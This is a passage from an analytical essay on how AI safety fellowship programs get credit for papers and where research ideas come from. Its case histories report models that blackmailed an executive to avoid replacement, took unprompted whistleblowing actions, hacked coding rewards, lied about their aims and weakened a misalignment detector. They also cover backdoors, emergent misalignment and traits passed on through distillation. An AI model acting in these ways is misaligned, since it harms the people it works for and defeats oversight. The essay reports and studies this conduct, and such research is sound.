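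The Alignment Science Blog, where Anthropic posts much of its safety research, offers a much smaller sample. Its index has 37 entries from July 2025 to July 2026, excluding one advertisement for the fellowship. Five are credited to fellows in Anthropic's calls for applications or MATS's project list: *Subliminal Learning*, *Petri*, *SLEIGHT-Bench*, *Model Spec Midtraining* and *AuditBench*. That is 14%, a minimum, because the index doesn't name authors and Anthropic's calls give only selected examples. Anthropic says 65% of fellows have published, which implies about 130 people, far more than five papers are likely to account for. Many more of the 37 entries could be fellows' work, and other fellows must have published elsewhere.

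### Several programs, one paper

*AuditBench*, a collection of models with hidden flaws for testing auditing methods, could be counted three times in a combined total of papers from MATS, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS lists it as a MATS project, with two fellows among its 11 authors. Anthropic has it on its blog, and four authors are or have been Anthropic mentors or researchers. Another author, Arthur Conmy, is at Google DeepMind.

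The dates also differ. AuditBench is listed under March 2026 on Anthropic's blog and under 1 October 2026 on MATS's list, so a count for the first half of 2026 would include it for Anthropic but not for MATS.

People can belong to more than one program. Anthropic says Alex Cloud worked on *Subliminal Learning* as one of its fellows. MATS lists Cloud as a fellow on one of its latest papers but only as an author on another from two months earlier. Anthropic credits "an Anthropic fellow" with a method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using a handful of observed attacks. The blog entry that matches this description dates from November 2024, a month before Anthropic announced its fellowship program.

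Funders could also claim credit for many of the same papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 120 conference papers that mention Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, more than the number with any Google DeepMind affiliation.

The next table applies four rules for crediting MATS to the 20 latest entries on its project list, dated from mid-September to early December 2026. It leaves out the six papers at the top of the page, which MATS seems to have chosen as highlights.

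| Counting rule | Credit to MATS |
|---|---|
| Every project on the list | 20 |
| MATS names at least one author as a fellow | 19 |
| The first author is a fellow | 16 |
| Each paper divided equally among its authors | 7.3 |

MATS's published totals appear to use the first rule or something close to it. Dividing credit for each paper equally among its authors reduces MATS's credit by almost two-thirds, because fellows fill only 33 of the 93 author places. That is probably too large a reduction, since coauthors rarely do equal amounts of work. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most, so the 16 papers with a fellow as first author are better evidence of how much fellows contributed.

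Older papers can have a very different mix of authors. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, one of the highlights, has one MATS fellow among 19 authors, most of them from Anthropic. Dividing the credit equally would give MATS about a twentieth of the paper. MATS gives its Google Scholar profile as the source for its citation total. If the profile includes this paper in the usual way, all of the paper's citations count towards that total.

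### Who did the work and who chose it

The 16 fellow-led papers are fairly strong evidence that fellows do a lot of research themselves instead of just helping on other people's projects. Author lists are much weaker evidence of who thought of the research questions.

Machine learning papers usually list supervisors last, so readers can't tell from the author order whether a supervisor planned the project or approved the fellow's own idea.

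Two recent papers on MATS's list show the problem. *"It's Just a Small Weapon"* has a MATS fellow, Mohammad Omar Khursheed, as first author and Fabien Roger of Anthropic as last author. The paper tests how well training a model to have a particular character survives later training that rewards bad behavior. Model spec midtraining, which Anthropic's fellows helped to develop, is one example of such character training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also led by a MATS fellow, is an attempt to detect hidden training runs from electricity use, so that countries could check compliance with an agreement on AI.

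The first paper's subject is much closer to a lab's interests than the second's, but each counts as one paper in MATS's total. Khursheed could still have proposed the first project, and a mentor could have assigned the second. Under the independence, extension and mentor readings, fellows would do most of the experiments, so a large number of papers led by fellows fits all three about equally well.

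## Case histories: papers that began as a lab's project

The history of a single paper can sometimes distinguish between these readings when a count of papers can't. Affiliation footnotes show who hosted each author, and acknowledgements often show who paid. Contribution statements list who did which part of the work, but seldom who suggested it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) divides credit among methodology, infrastructure, an interface, case studies, writing and leadership, and the person who first proposed the project could be listed under any of several of these. Authors' own accounts are often the only direct evidence of who had the idea, and people usually write them after a project has succeeded. Citations are more reliable evidence of whose earlier work a paper extends.

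Famous papers are also a biased sample, because successful projects get announcements and follow-ups while a failed one may leave only a title on a list. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished projects of Anthropic's fellows were more often the mentors' ideas or the fellows' own. One of the better records of ordinary projects is the list of talks and posters from MATS's summer 2025 cohort, published soon after the program ended (MATS, 2025). The list gives the fellow, the mentor and a short abstract for each project, but not who thought of it.

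All five cases below come from Anthropic, which publicized each one and uses most of them to recruit new fellows. They can show how a lab's project becomes a fellow's paper, but not how common such projects are or what happens at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Circuit-tracing tools

In May 2025 Anthropic released a free software library for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer. The fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

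The library produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes from a particular prompt to its next word. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the possible next words and, in between, units called features that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. An arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributes to the second.

To build the graph, researchers have to simplify the model. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Single neurons can be hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates an MLP's output while using only a few of its own units, called features, at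 a time. They then replace the MLPs with transcoders, hold attention fixed at the pattern it had on the prompt, and add a correction for the transcoders' errors.

After these changes, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is how active feature *s* is on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two features. Working backward from the predicted word gives the whole graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing about nine nodes in ten while losing around 20% of the behavior the graph explains. The last step is to strengthen or weaken some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

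Anthropic had published the method two months before it released the library. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated it on a small 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute directly to every later layer, which shortens the paths through the graph. They also published advice on training these transcoders, details of the pruning and the code for an interactive display. They acknowledged that the graphs show what information attention moved but not why, so they miss the interesting part of some answers. They also reported that without the correction, the simplified version of the small model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts.

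Outsiders still lacked working code for the central algorithm, and they needed transcoders for more of the models they could download. The fellows supplied the code and many of the transcoders. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. The library saves memory by loading parts of the transcoders from disk only as needed. Users can start from a single prompt, whereas earlier tools required them to build a dataset.

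One of their tests used a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to repeat a result from Anthropic's companion paper. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave Austin a probability of 44%, and the graph showed Texas features on the path from Dallas to Austin. When Hanna and colleagues reversed the Texas features and amplified the California ones, Sacramento became the most likely answer, at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%.

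Anthropic says the fellows led the project but doesn't say who suggested it. The mentors very probably did, because Ameisen and Lindsey are the first two names on the paper that introduced the method, and Anthropic's fellows normally choose from projects that mentors pitch. The fellows' own decisions were probably about design, such as which models to support and how to fit them into limited memory. Anthropic paid for their time, and Hanna and colleagues thank the fellowship for "enabling and supporting" the work.

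"Lab project" is still only a partial description, because the method has an important source outside Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is essentially that of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Jacob Dunefsky (Yale), Philippe Chlenski (Columbia) and Neel Nanda trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and worked out how to split each connection into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't, as in the formula above. In a blind comparison of 50 transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, the standard tool at the time, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others. Nanda, who lists no employer on the paper, also mentors for MATS, so the paper may itself have been a fellowship project.

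Dunefsky and colleagues write that two earlier works proposed transcoders but did not explore them. Adly Templeton, the lead author of one, is also an author of *Circuit Tracing*. The idea therefore seems to have passed from Anthropic to outside researchers, back to Anthropic, and out again through the fellowship.

Hanna also had a research agenda before becoming a fellow. Hanna had earlier found how GPT-2 small predicts that a war that began in 1711 ended in a later year, and Dunefsky and colleagues had used that finding as a test case. Anthropic may have chosen the project, but it gave the project to someone who already worked on circuits.

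The paper's affiliations don't make any of this clear. It lists Hanna under the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski under Anthropic, although according to a footnote they contributed equally and the work was part of the fellowship.

Other groups would probably have built something similar. By August 2025, when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint report, EleutherAI had independently released its own library and Goodfire had an internal version. Anthropic's release also depended on others. Decode built the online interface on its site Neuronpedia, and the first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, whose authors include Nanda and Arthur Conmy. The fellows' main contribution may have been to make the method easy to use. By the time of the joint report, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia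 without needing to write code.

### Petri

Petri is a tool for testing how a model behaves in situations that would be slow to set up by hand. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of the situation to explore. One example seed in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a user who is at the start of a manic episode and wants support for destructive plans.

A language model called the auditor reads the seed, plans an approach and starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can play the user, write the target's instructions, invent tools for it and make up their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy, so researchers know which conversations to read first.

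Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models and 111 seeds. On an overall measure of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first, marginally ahead of GPT-5, with both scoring around 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o did worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculates about whether it is being tested, which makes comparisons harder.

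The individual transcripts were more informative than the ranking. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more freedom, and less often when the company's leaders weren't involved. A few attempts were over harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may partly be following familiar story patterns instead of trying to prevent harm.

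The next version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), made it harder for a target to detect the test. It combined more realistic seeds with a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. However, some targets behaved better only because they missed temptations that the developers had made less obvious. *Petri 2.0* also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and used two auditors and three judges, which gives 1,086 scores for each target. The auditors and judges came from different companies, which partly addresses the worry about Anthropic grading itself.

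Accounts of Petri's origins differ. MATS's summer 2025 list describes it as Kai Fronsdal's project, with Stephen McAleer as mentor, but MATS's page for the paper names Isha Gupta as the fellow and Fronsdal only as an author. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Petri came out of both MATS and its own fellowship, but mentioned only its own fellowship in a later announcement. These accounts can all be true. If they are, MATS's donors may have paid for part of a tool that Anthropic now describes as a product of its own program.

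The idea for Petri most likely came from Anthropic, which had already used auditing agents to assess its Claude 4 models, released before the summer cohort began. Petri turned that internal practice into a tool other people could run. Fronsdal's MATS abstract emphasizes that tests take 10 to 20 minutes instead of weeks. The fellows probably made many of the decisions about how the tool works, but the credits don't show which were theirs and which were made by co-authors such as Sara Price of Anthropic.

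Gupta's next paper is slightly better evidence of a fellow's own line of work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows one chosen behavior, whereas Petri searches widely for anything worrying. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviors. But Gupta was already working on Bloom under McAleer in the summer of 2025, alongside Petri, so it may also have come from McAleer's plan.

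Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its tests of Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people would see the results as neutral.

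### Agentic misalignment and persona vectors

The study of agentic misalignment is the clearest lab project of the five. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, emails reveal that an executive who plans to replace the model is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The scenario gave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is a poor estimate of their behavior in ordinary use.

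In its recruitment material, Anthropic credits the agentic misalignment study to its fellows. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes it only as a case study that Anthropic released. The paper also says that Anthropic had encountered agentic misalignment while assessing Claude 4 during training. The study showed that other companies' models had the problem too. Anthropic supplied the mentors and, by its own account, the fellowship. The fellows presumably had some freedom over the scenarios, but the question seems to have come from the lab.

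*Persona Vectors* (2025), by the Anthropic fellows Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi with three others, is a less clear-cut case. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. To find one, the researchers have the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user and to be candid, and subtract the average activity under one instruction from the average under the other. They did this for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up, using two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The more that further training shifted a model along one of these directions, the more it showed the trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Adding the vector during training could prevent the change, because training no longer had to shift the model in that direction.

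Lindsey supervised this project too, and Anthropic's fellowship supported it. But its central technique, subtracting averages to find a direction, was already established, and Arditi, one of the fellows, had used it before the fellowship in a well-known paper on how models refuse requests. Lindsey may have proposed the question, but Arditi had more experience with the technique than someone hired only to carry out the work would have had. Another co-author, Owain Evans of Truthful AI, worked outside the labs.

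### Model spec midtraining

The most recent case began as an attempt to reduce the misbehavior that Lynch and colleagues had documented. Some developers write a specification of how a model should behave, then train the model on example conversations that follow it. The examples can leave the reasons for the behavior unclear, and the model may generalize from them incorrectly.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it before training it on example conversations. They first tested this on two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, using the same conversations for both, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that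 explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

They then tested whether the extra stage made models safer. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of agentic misalignment tests and Qwen3-32B in 54%. Training with both stages lowered the rates to 5% and 7%. A comparison method, based on OpenAI's practice of training on conversations with written-out reasoning, lowered them to 48% and 14%. The advantage may not last at larger scales, since the comparison method caught up on Qwen3-32B when given enough training conversations.

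Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers list the Anthropic Fellows Program as their affiliation, and Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov of Anthropic advised them. Three days after the fellows' post, Kutasov and Adam Jermyn published *Teaching Claude Why*, on Anthropic's response to agentic misalignment. Marks and Price co-wrote both. The two projects look like parts of one team's plan because they address the same problem, share three people, and were published so close together. The fellows' results may still have influenced the internal project.

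The fellows also studied what a specification should contain. They compared a bare list of rules with the same list plus explanations and the same list plus more detailed rules. Both additions helped. Qwen2.5-32B misused its rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with more rules, and 2% with explanations. Li and colleagues connect this to a difference between OpenAI's specification, which relies more on rules, and Anthropic's constitution, which relies more on judgment. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, as does anyone else who trains models this way.

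The mentor reading doesn't fit Marks well. Before this project, Marks had led research with academic co-authors on feature circuits, a subject much closer to Hanna's work than to model specifications. The project resembles the team's current priorities more than Marks's earlier papers, though one change of subject is weak evidence.

The table gives the most likely origin of each project. The "probably" entries are inferences from authorship, dates and earlier work.

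| Project | Source of the question | Supervisors | Who paid the fellows | Earlier work it extends | What the fellows decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-tracing tools | Probably the mentors | Ameisen and Lindsey, Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's method and Dunefsky and colleagues | Probably the software design and choice of models |
| Petri | Probably Anthropic staff | McAleer, according to MATS | Probably MATS and Anthropic | Anthropic's internal auditing agents | Probably much of the tool's design |
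| Agentic misalignment | Probably Anthropic's tests of Claude 4 | Anthropic researchers | Anthropic | The Claude 4 assessment | Unclear, perhaps the scenarios |
| Persona vectors | Unclear | Lindsey, Anthropic | Anthropic | Earlier work on directions, including Arditi's | Unclear, perhaps the technique |
| Model spec midtraining | Probably the advisers' team | Marks and Kutasov, Anthropic | Anthropic | The agentic misalignment tests and OpenAI's training method | Unclear, perhaps the experiments on specifications |

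The questions in four of the five papers fit the extension reading. Only the circuit-tracing tools have a central method that is documented as coming from outside the lab, though the method for persona vectors probably did too.

### What other researchers did with the tools

A defender of these projects could accept all of this and still argue that their effect matters more than their origin. When fellows turn a lab's private method into free software, people outside the lab can use it to study their own questions. The fellows' project follows the lab's agenda, but it may make later projects more independent.

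Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied a linguistic question, how models read ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may or may not be what the suspect changed. They used transcoder circuits to help answer it. Nathan Delisle, a summer 2025 MATS fellow mentored by Steven Adler and Girish Sastry, asked whether the results on agentic misalignment also hold when models write code.

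Some of the later work by outsiders is useful but fills gaps that Anthropic had already listed as open problems. Ameisen and colleagues named attention as one of the most important directions for future research, and Neuronpedia now offers a version of circuit tracing from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention. Easy tools can reinforce this pattern by making some questions much easier to study than others. Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can break up larger patterns. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas the graphs show something more like a lookup table.

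Outsiders can also use a published method to question it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with ordinary neurons in place of trained features and got similar results. Ameisen and colleagues had said neurons could work, but by their own measures they had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. If neurons are good enough, many researchers won't need the expensive transcoders.

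Petri is easier to adapt than the circuit-tracing tools because its users write the seeds themselves and can test closed models through public interfaces. The default seeds and scores still reflect what its developers thought was worth checking. One project that MATS lists goes well beyond those defaults by breaking Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then using Petri to look for conversations in which the companies' models violate them. A lab could run the same audit on itself, but it would have less reason to publish a bad result.

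## Case histories: ideas that began outside the labs and were taken up by them

The independence reading depends on cases in which people outside the frontier labs pose a question and the labs act on the answer. Emergent misalignment is the best candidate. Subliminal learning and inoculation prompting, which grew partly out of the same work, have more mixed origins.

Labs can take up outside ideas with very different levels of commitment. Citing a paper takes only a sentence. Replicating or extending a result takes researchers' time and computing, so it shows that the lab has moved some effort to the question. Using an idea to train a model for customers is a bigger commitment, since a mistake could spoil the product. Labs disclose little about how they train their models, so outsiders probably don't hear about every case of this.

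### Emergent misalignment

The discovery came out of another project, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Owain Evans had left the University of Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, whose researchers wanted to know how much language models understand about themselves. They trained GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. In January 2025, they reported that the model then described its own decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data didn't include words like "risk".

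The team then tried code, collecting 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. After training on these, GPT-4o rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The low alignment score made the researchers wonder whether the model was actually misaligned. Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. Its answers to harmless questions revealed more, and when the researchers asked what to do about a tiresome husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. Jan Betley of Truthful AI called the result a "totally accidental finding".

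The team published its results in February 2025. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. Several open models also became misaligned, so the cause wasn't specific to OpenAI's training.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Evans described two controls that helped to isolate the cause of the misalignment. When the researchers removed the flaws from the code and kept everything else, the misalignment disappeared. It mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example for a computer security class. Bad code alone was therefore not enough to explain the misalignment,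 and the model seems to have learned from the assistant deceiving someone who trusted it.

Models trained to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than models trained on insecure code. Training on numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, also made a model malicious.

Probably no lab had listed this question as a priority, because hardly anyone expected the answer. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied some of the materials, but neither had used them to investigate this question. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, and the coding examples came from data in a 2024 paper by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

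Emergent misalignment shows that researchers outside the labs can set an agenda, but it is weaker evidence that fellowships help them do so. Truthful AI is a research nonprofit, and MATS contributed one fellow, Daniel Tan, to a team of eight. The team might well have set the same agenda without a fellowship program.

### How the finding spread in 2025

Outsiders extended the result before any lab published on it. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on 23 April 2025, that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared in reasoning models and in models not yet trained on human preferences.

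In June, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner, MATS fellows under Neel Nanda, replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips on extreme sports. Quanta Magazine, which identifies the researchers by their university, Imperial College London, reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the original work. The two figures come from different models, so the new data may not explain the whole gap. The new datasets also worked on weaker models, which had responded little to insecure code. This was the more useful advance, because anyone with a modest budget could now study the effect and examine the affected model's internals.

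Soligo and Turner then asked why a model doesn't learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other answers. Their post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes how hard it was to produce such a model. Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led to bad answers on about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't help much, since the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad.

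Soligo and Turner confined the bad advice to medicine by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside it. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This narrow solution fitted the training data less well than the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. It also needed larger changes to the model, and random noise damaged it faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

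One commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a model trained on the advice might simply be recovering that instruction. That would make the breadth of the effect less surprising.

OpenAI published its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), that same month. It reproduced the effect with insecure code and with wrong advice in eight other fields, from law to car maintenance. It also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the model had no hidden instruction to recover from somebody else's text. This partly answers the commenter's objection.

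Wang and colleagues could also examine GPT-4o's internals, which Truthful AI couldn't. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and compared the features before and after the harmful training. They then artificially strengthened each of the 1,000 features that had increased most. Of the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, the most important was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the bad behavior. About 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

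OpenAI took only four months to replicate and extend the work on emergent misalignment. Its paper, by Wang and colleagues, also cites a 2025 paper by Soligo and co-authors alongside other work on directions inside models, so the fellows' work reached a lab almost at once. But that work was already connected to a lab. Soligo and colleagues' later conference paper lists Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, both of Google DeepMind, as co-authors. It isn't clear whether the fellows or Nanda first suggested working on emergent misalignment, but a lab researcher supervised the reproduction best known as academic work.

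Anthropic later ran a more realistic test of whether the same thing could happen by accident in its own kind of training. Hubinger and Monte MacDiarmid discussed the work on Big Technology's *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad* on 3 December 2025. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and began to consider harmful goals and to lie about its aims. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, when the researchers asked the model for help with the study's code, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

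Evans describes Anthropic's study as an attempt to make the Truthful AI experiment more realistic. He has an interest in saying so, but the order of publication supports the claim. OpenAI had looked for a similar effect in models that cheated on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The two companies studied much the same question, which a nonprofit had raised, and got partly different answers.

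Some researchers doubt that the effect is as solid as this history suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. The models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, but this mostly disappeared once the researchers corrected for a difference in length between the good and bad examples. This finding may also be relevant to other reports of fast recovery.

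### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and six co-authors reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on those numbers. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the student also chose the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

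A misaligned teacher could pass on its faults in the same way. Its students were more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers such as 666 and 911. Companies often train cheaper models on the output of better ones, a process called distillation. Removing every visibly bad answer from that output may not stop the teacher's faults from reaching the cheaper model.

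Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical version, run on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. In each case, the teacher is the original model with an instruction such as "You love cats." The researchers remove any reference to the trait from the teacher's answers and use 10,000 of those answers to train the student, a fresh copy of the original model without the instruction. They then ask the student 50 questions and count how often the trait appears.

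Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Suppose a small change *d* in a model's weights gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. If the student starts from the original weights and learns to shrink the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

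$$d \cdot (J^{\top} J d) = \lVert J d \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

and a squared length can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts at all therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change in weights, or at worst sideways to it. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee fails.

The theorem is weaker than the experiments in some ways. It covers only a small step and doesn't show that the trait will become strong enough to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed. If the teacher's preference for cats comes only from an instruction, its weights are the same as the original model's, so that version needs a further explanation.

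In the original experiments, the trait passed only between very similar models, such as two versions of the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this similarity is necessary because the student must start with the same accidental links between traits and numbers. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which fits this explanation. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) found transfer between base models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures. Shared ancestry evidently makes the effect more reliable, but it no longer looks strictly necessary.

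Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references to the trait had survived the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including a claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the model. The October experiments count against that claim, since transfer also occurred without LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also pass from teacher to student, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss part of the effect.

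### Who proposed subliminal learning

Several groups can claim credit for this paper. Cloud and Le worked on it as Anthropic fellows. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Evans are listed last, the usual place for supervisors. Betley and Sztyber-Betley, who had worked on emergent misalignment, are also authors. Scientific American described Cloud as an Anthropic research fellow, while Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, described the research as Evans's. Both descriptions are fair, but neither identifies who had the idea.

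Most likely, the question behind the July experiment grew out of Truthful AI's research and Anthropic paid the fellows who did much of the work, but this is an inference from dates and author lists. In February, Truthful AI's researchers had made a model malicious by training it on numbers with ugly associations. An obvious next question was whether numbers without such associations would do the same, and the July experiment tested almost exactly that. But Cloud had worked since at least 2024 on controlling what a model learns in training, and could have reached the question that way.

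If that is right, the case doesn't fit the extension reading, even though Anthropic paid the fellows and counts the paper among their results. An outside mentor can bring an outside agenda into a lab's own program. The lab gains too. *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le* describes Le's move from independent research to the fellowship and then to a full-time job at Anthropic.

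University researchers soon began studying the effect too. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a project by Zur, Loftus and colleagues at Stanford, Northeastern, Columbia and the Technion, proposed that the signal travels through entangled tokens, where raising the probability of one word also raises that of an unrelated number. *Nature* published the original paper in April 2026. No frontier lab seems to have announced a change to its training because of it, though a lab could easily have added a check to its distillation process without telling anyone.

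### Inoculation prompting

The third idea, inoculation prompting, started as one of the controls for emergent misalignment. In that control, a model trained on insecure code stayed well behaved when the users in the training examples had asked for the flaws. A developer with flawed training data can therefore insert an instruction to misbehave into the training examples and leave it out when people use the model. This probably works because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, so training changes the model's general character less.

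Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, who wrote *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), worked mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, with grants from Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Tan and Niels Warncke had both been co-authors on the emergent misalignment paper.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one that contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced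 the later misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow task.

For insecure code, an instruction that described the flaws worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention them had no effect. The method could also disarm a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even when the researchers didn't know what the trigger was. There were early signs that it could block subliminal learning. However, some later instructions could still bring out the bad behavior.

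Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) gave their paper the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar were Anthropic fellows, five other authors were at MATS, and the four advisers came from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Constellation. Unlike Tan's group, they measured whether a model could still learn a useful skill from the flawed data. The table lists their four settings.

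| Skill to learn | Fault in the training data | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Solutions that pass only the visible test | More correct solutions; two of four prompts beat the untrained model |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | The best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding common divisors | Praise for a user who is always right | Most prompts that asserted the user was right reduced false agreement |
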